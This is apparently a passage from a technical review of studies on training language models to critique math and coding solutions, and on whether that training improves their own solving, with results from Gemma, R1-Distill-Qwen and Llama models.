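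An earlier study shows how close a critique can come to a solution. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to check answers by writing out their reasoning and then "Yes" or "No". They trained the models to solve problems at the same time:

total loss = checking loss + λ × solving loss

The weight λ sets how much solving counts in training. Some solving practice improved checking on every task, but too much made checking worse. For Gemma-7B on GSM8K, a weight of 1/4 worked well. Adding written checks to the training data also improved solving, compared with training on correct solutions alone. Solving was measured by the share of problems on which at least one of several attempts was right.

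The gain in solving was larger on word puzzles than on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues point out that a program had written the checks for the puzzles, so they were free of errors, while a language model had written those for GSM8K. But the puzzle checks were also close to direct practice at solving. In one puzzle, the model has to give the last letters of several names, and in the check it has to judge whether "b" is the last letter of "J a c o b". A model that learns to do this check has practised the step it needs to solve the puzzle.

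The reflection study comes closest to separating the effect of critique from that of practice, because it compares training on equal numbers of critiques and solutions by the same model. Training on critiques gave the better result, so practice in writing ordinary solutions doesn't explain the whole gain. But the critiques may have covered harder problems. In the best mixture, two-thirds of the critiques corrected a wrong solution, so they covered problems the model had failed at least once. The correct solutions probably came more often from problems it found easy.

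The study also tested whether the models had become better critics. They received another model's solutions to the AIME 2024 problems and could criticise and correct them once. Before correction, 23.3% of the solutions were right. After correction by the original R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 20.0% were right. Training that model on its own critiques raised this to 33.3%, and training it on R1's critiques raised it to 40.0%.

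So critique and solving both improved, as we would expect if they shared a feature. But one version was the better critic even though both solved about 60% of the problems themselves. Both solved far more problems on their own than they corrected, so they must often have accepted or failed to repair wrong answers to problems they could usually solve. These differences are rough because they come from only 30 problems, but they suggest that a model's skill at solving does not automatically carry over to its critiques.

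Training on critiques without the corrected working would directly test whether the gains come from practice at solving problems. The model would learn to identify the faulty step and explain the error, but not to finish the problem. The *VeriThinker* models learned to give verdicts without any written reasoning and still became slightly better at solving. The much larger gains from critiques could come from practice, from the extra detail about each fault, or from a change in how the model writes.

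### When critique training does not help

Training on critiques did the clearest harm to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Wang, Song and colleagues trained it on the WebInstruct critiques, the same kind of data that had worked well in the first study, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. DeepSeek had made this model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that gained most from those critiques. The difference is that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had since learned to reason at length, while the WebInstruct critiques are short.

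With 16 attempts per problem, accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.0%, a difference of one problem. The model could still solve nearly all the problems it had solved before, but did so less often. Critique training seems to have made a useful behavior less common in this model, much as it may have made one more common in the original. The researchers didn't train the model on short solutions to the same questions, so it's unclear whether the critiques caused the decline or any short text would have.

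Small models and strong models have also gained little. In the reflection study, the two models with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 0.5 and 0.1 points. Results were mixed in the one-problem study for models that were already good at reasoning, as we would expect if the method mainly brings out unused ability.

For programming, *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct critiques. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on both critiques and programming tasks scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than a model trained only on programming. But training on critiques alone worked less well than training on programming alone. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between writing critiques and writing programs. That mismatch would matter less if both tasks relied mainly on the same internal features.

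Other studies report better answers only when a critique is available during the test. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to accept a critic's useful corrections and resist harmful ones, which is a different skill from solving. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, and the researchers stress that better first answers alone don't explain the gain. *Double-Checker* (2025) likewise emphasises the model's self-critique while it answers. These gains don't count as spillover, because they can disappear when the model has to answer without a critique.

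In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded critics when their critiques helped other models write better answers. This is the training closest to building an overseer. With critiques from a trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct critic, five solvers got 32.3% of MATH problems right after revision, compared with 25.4% using the same critic before training. The main experiments do not test whether the critic itself became better at solving. Having it solve the same MATH problems before and after training would be an easy way to find out.
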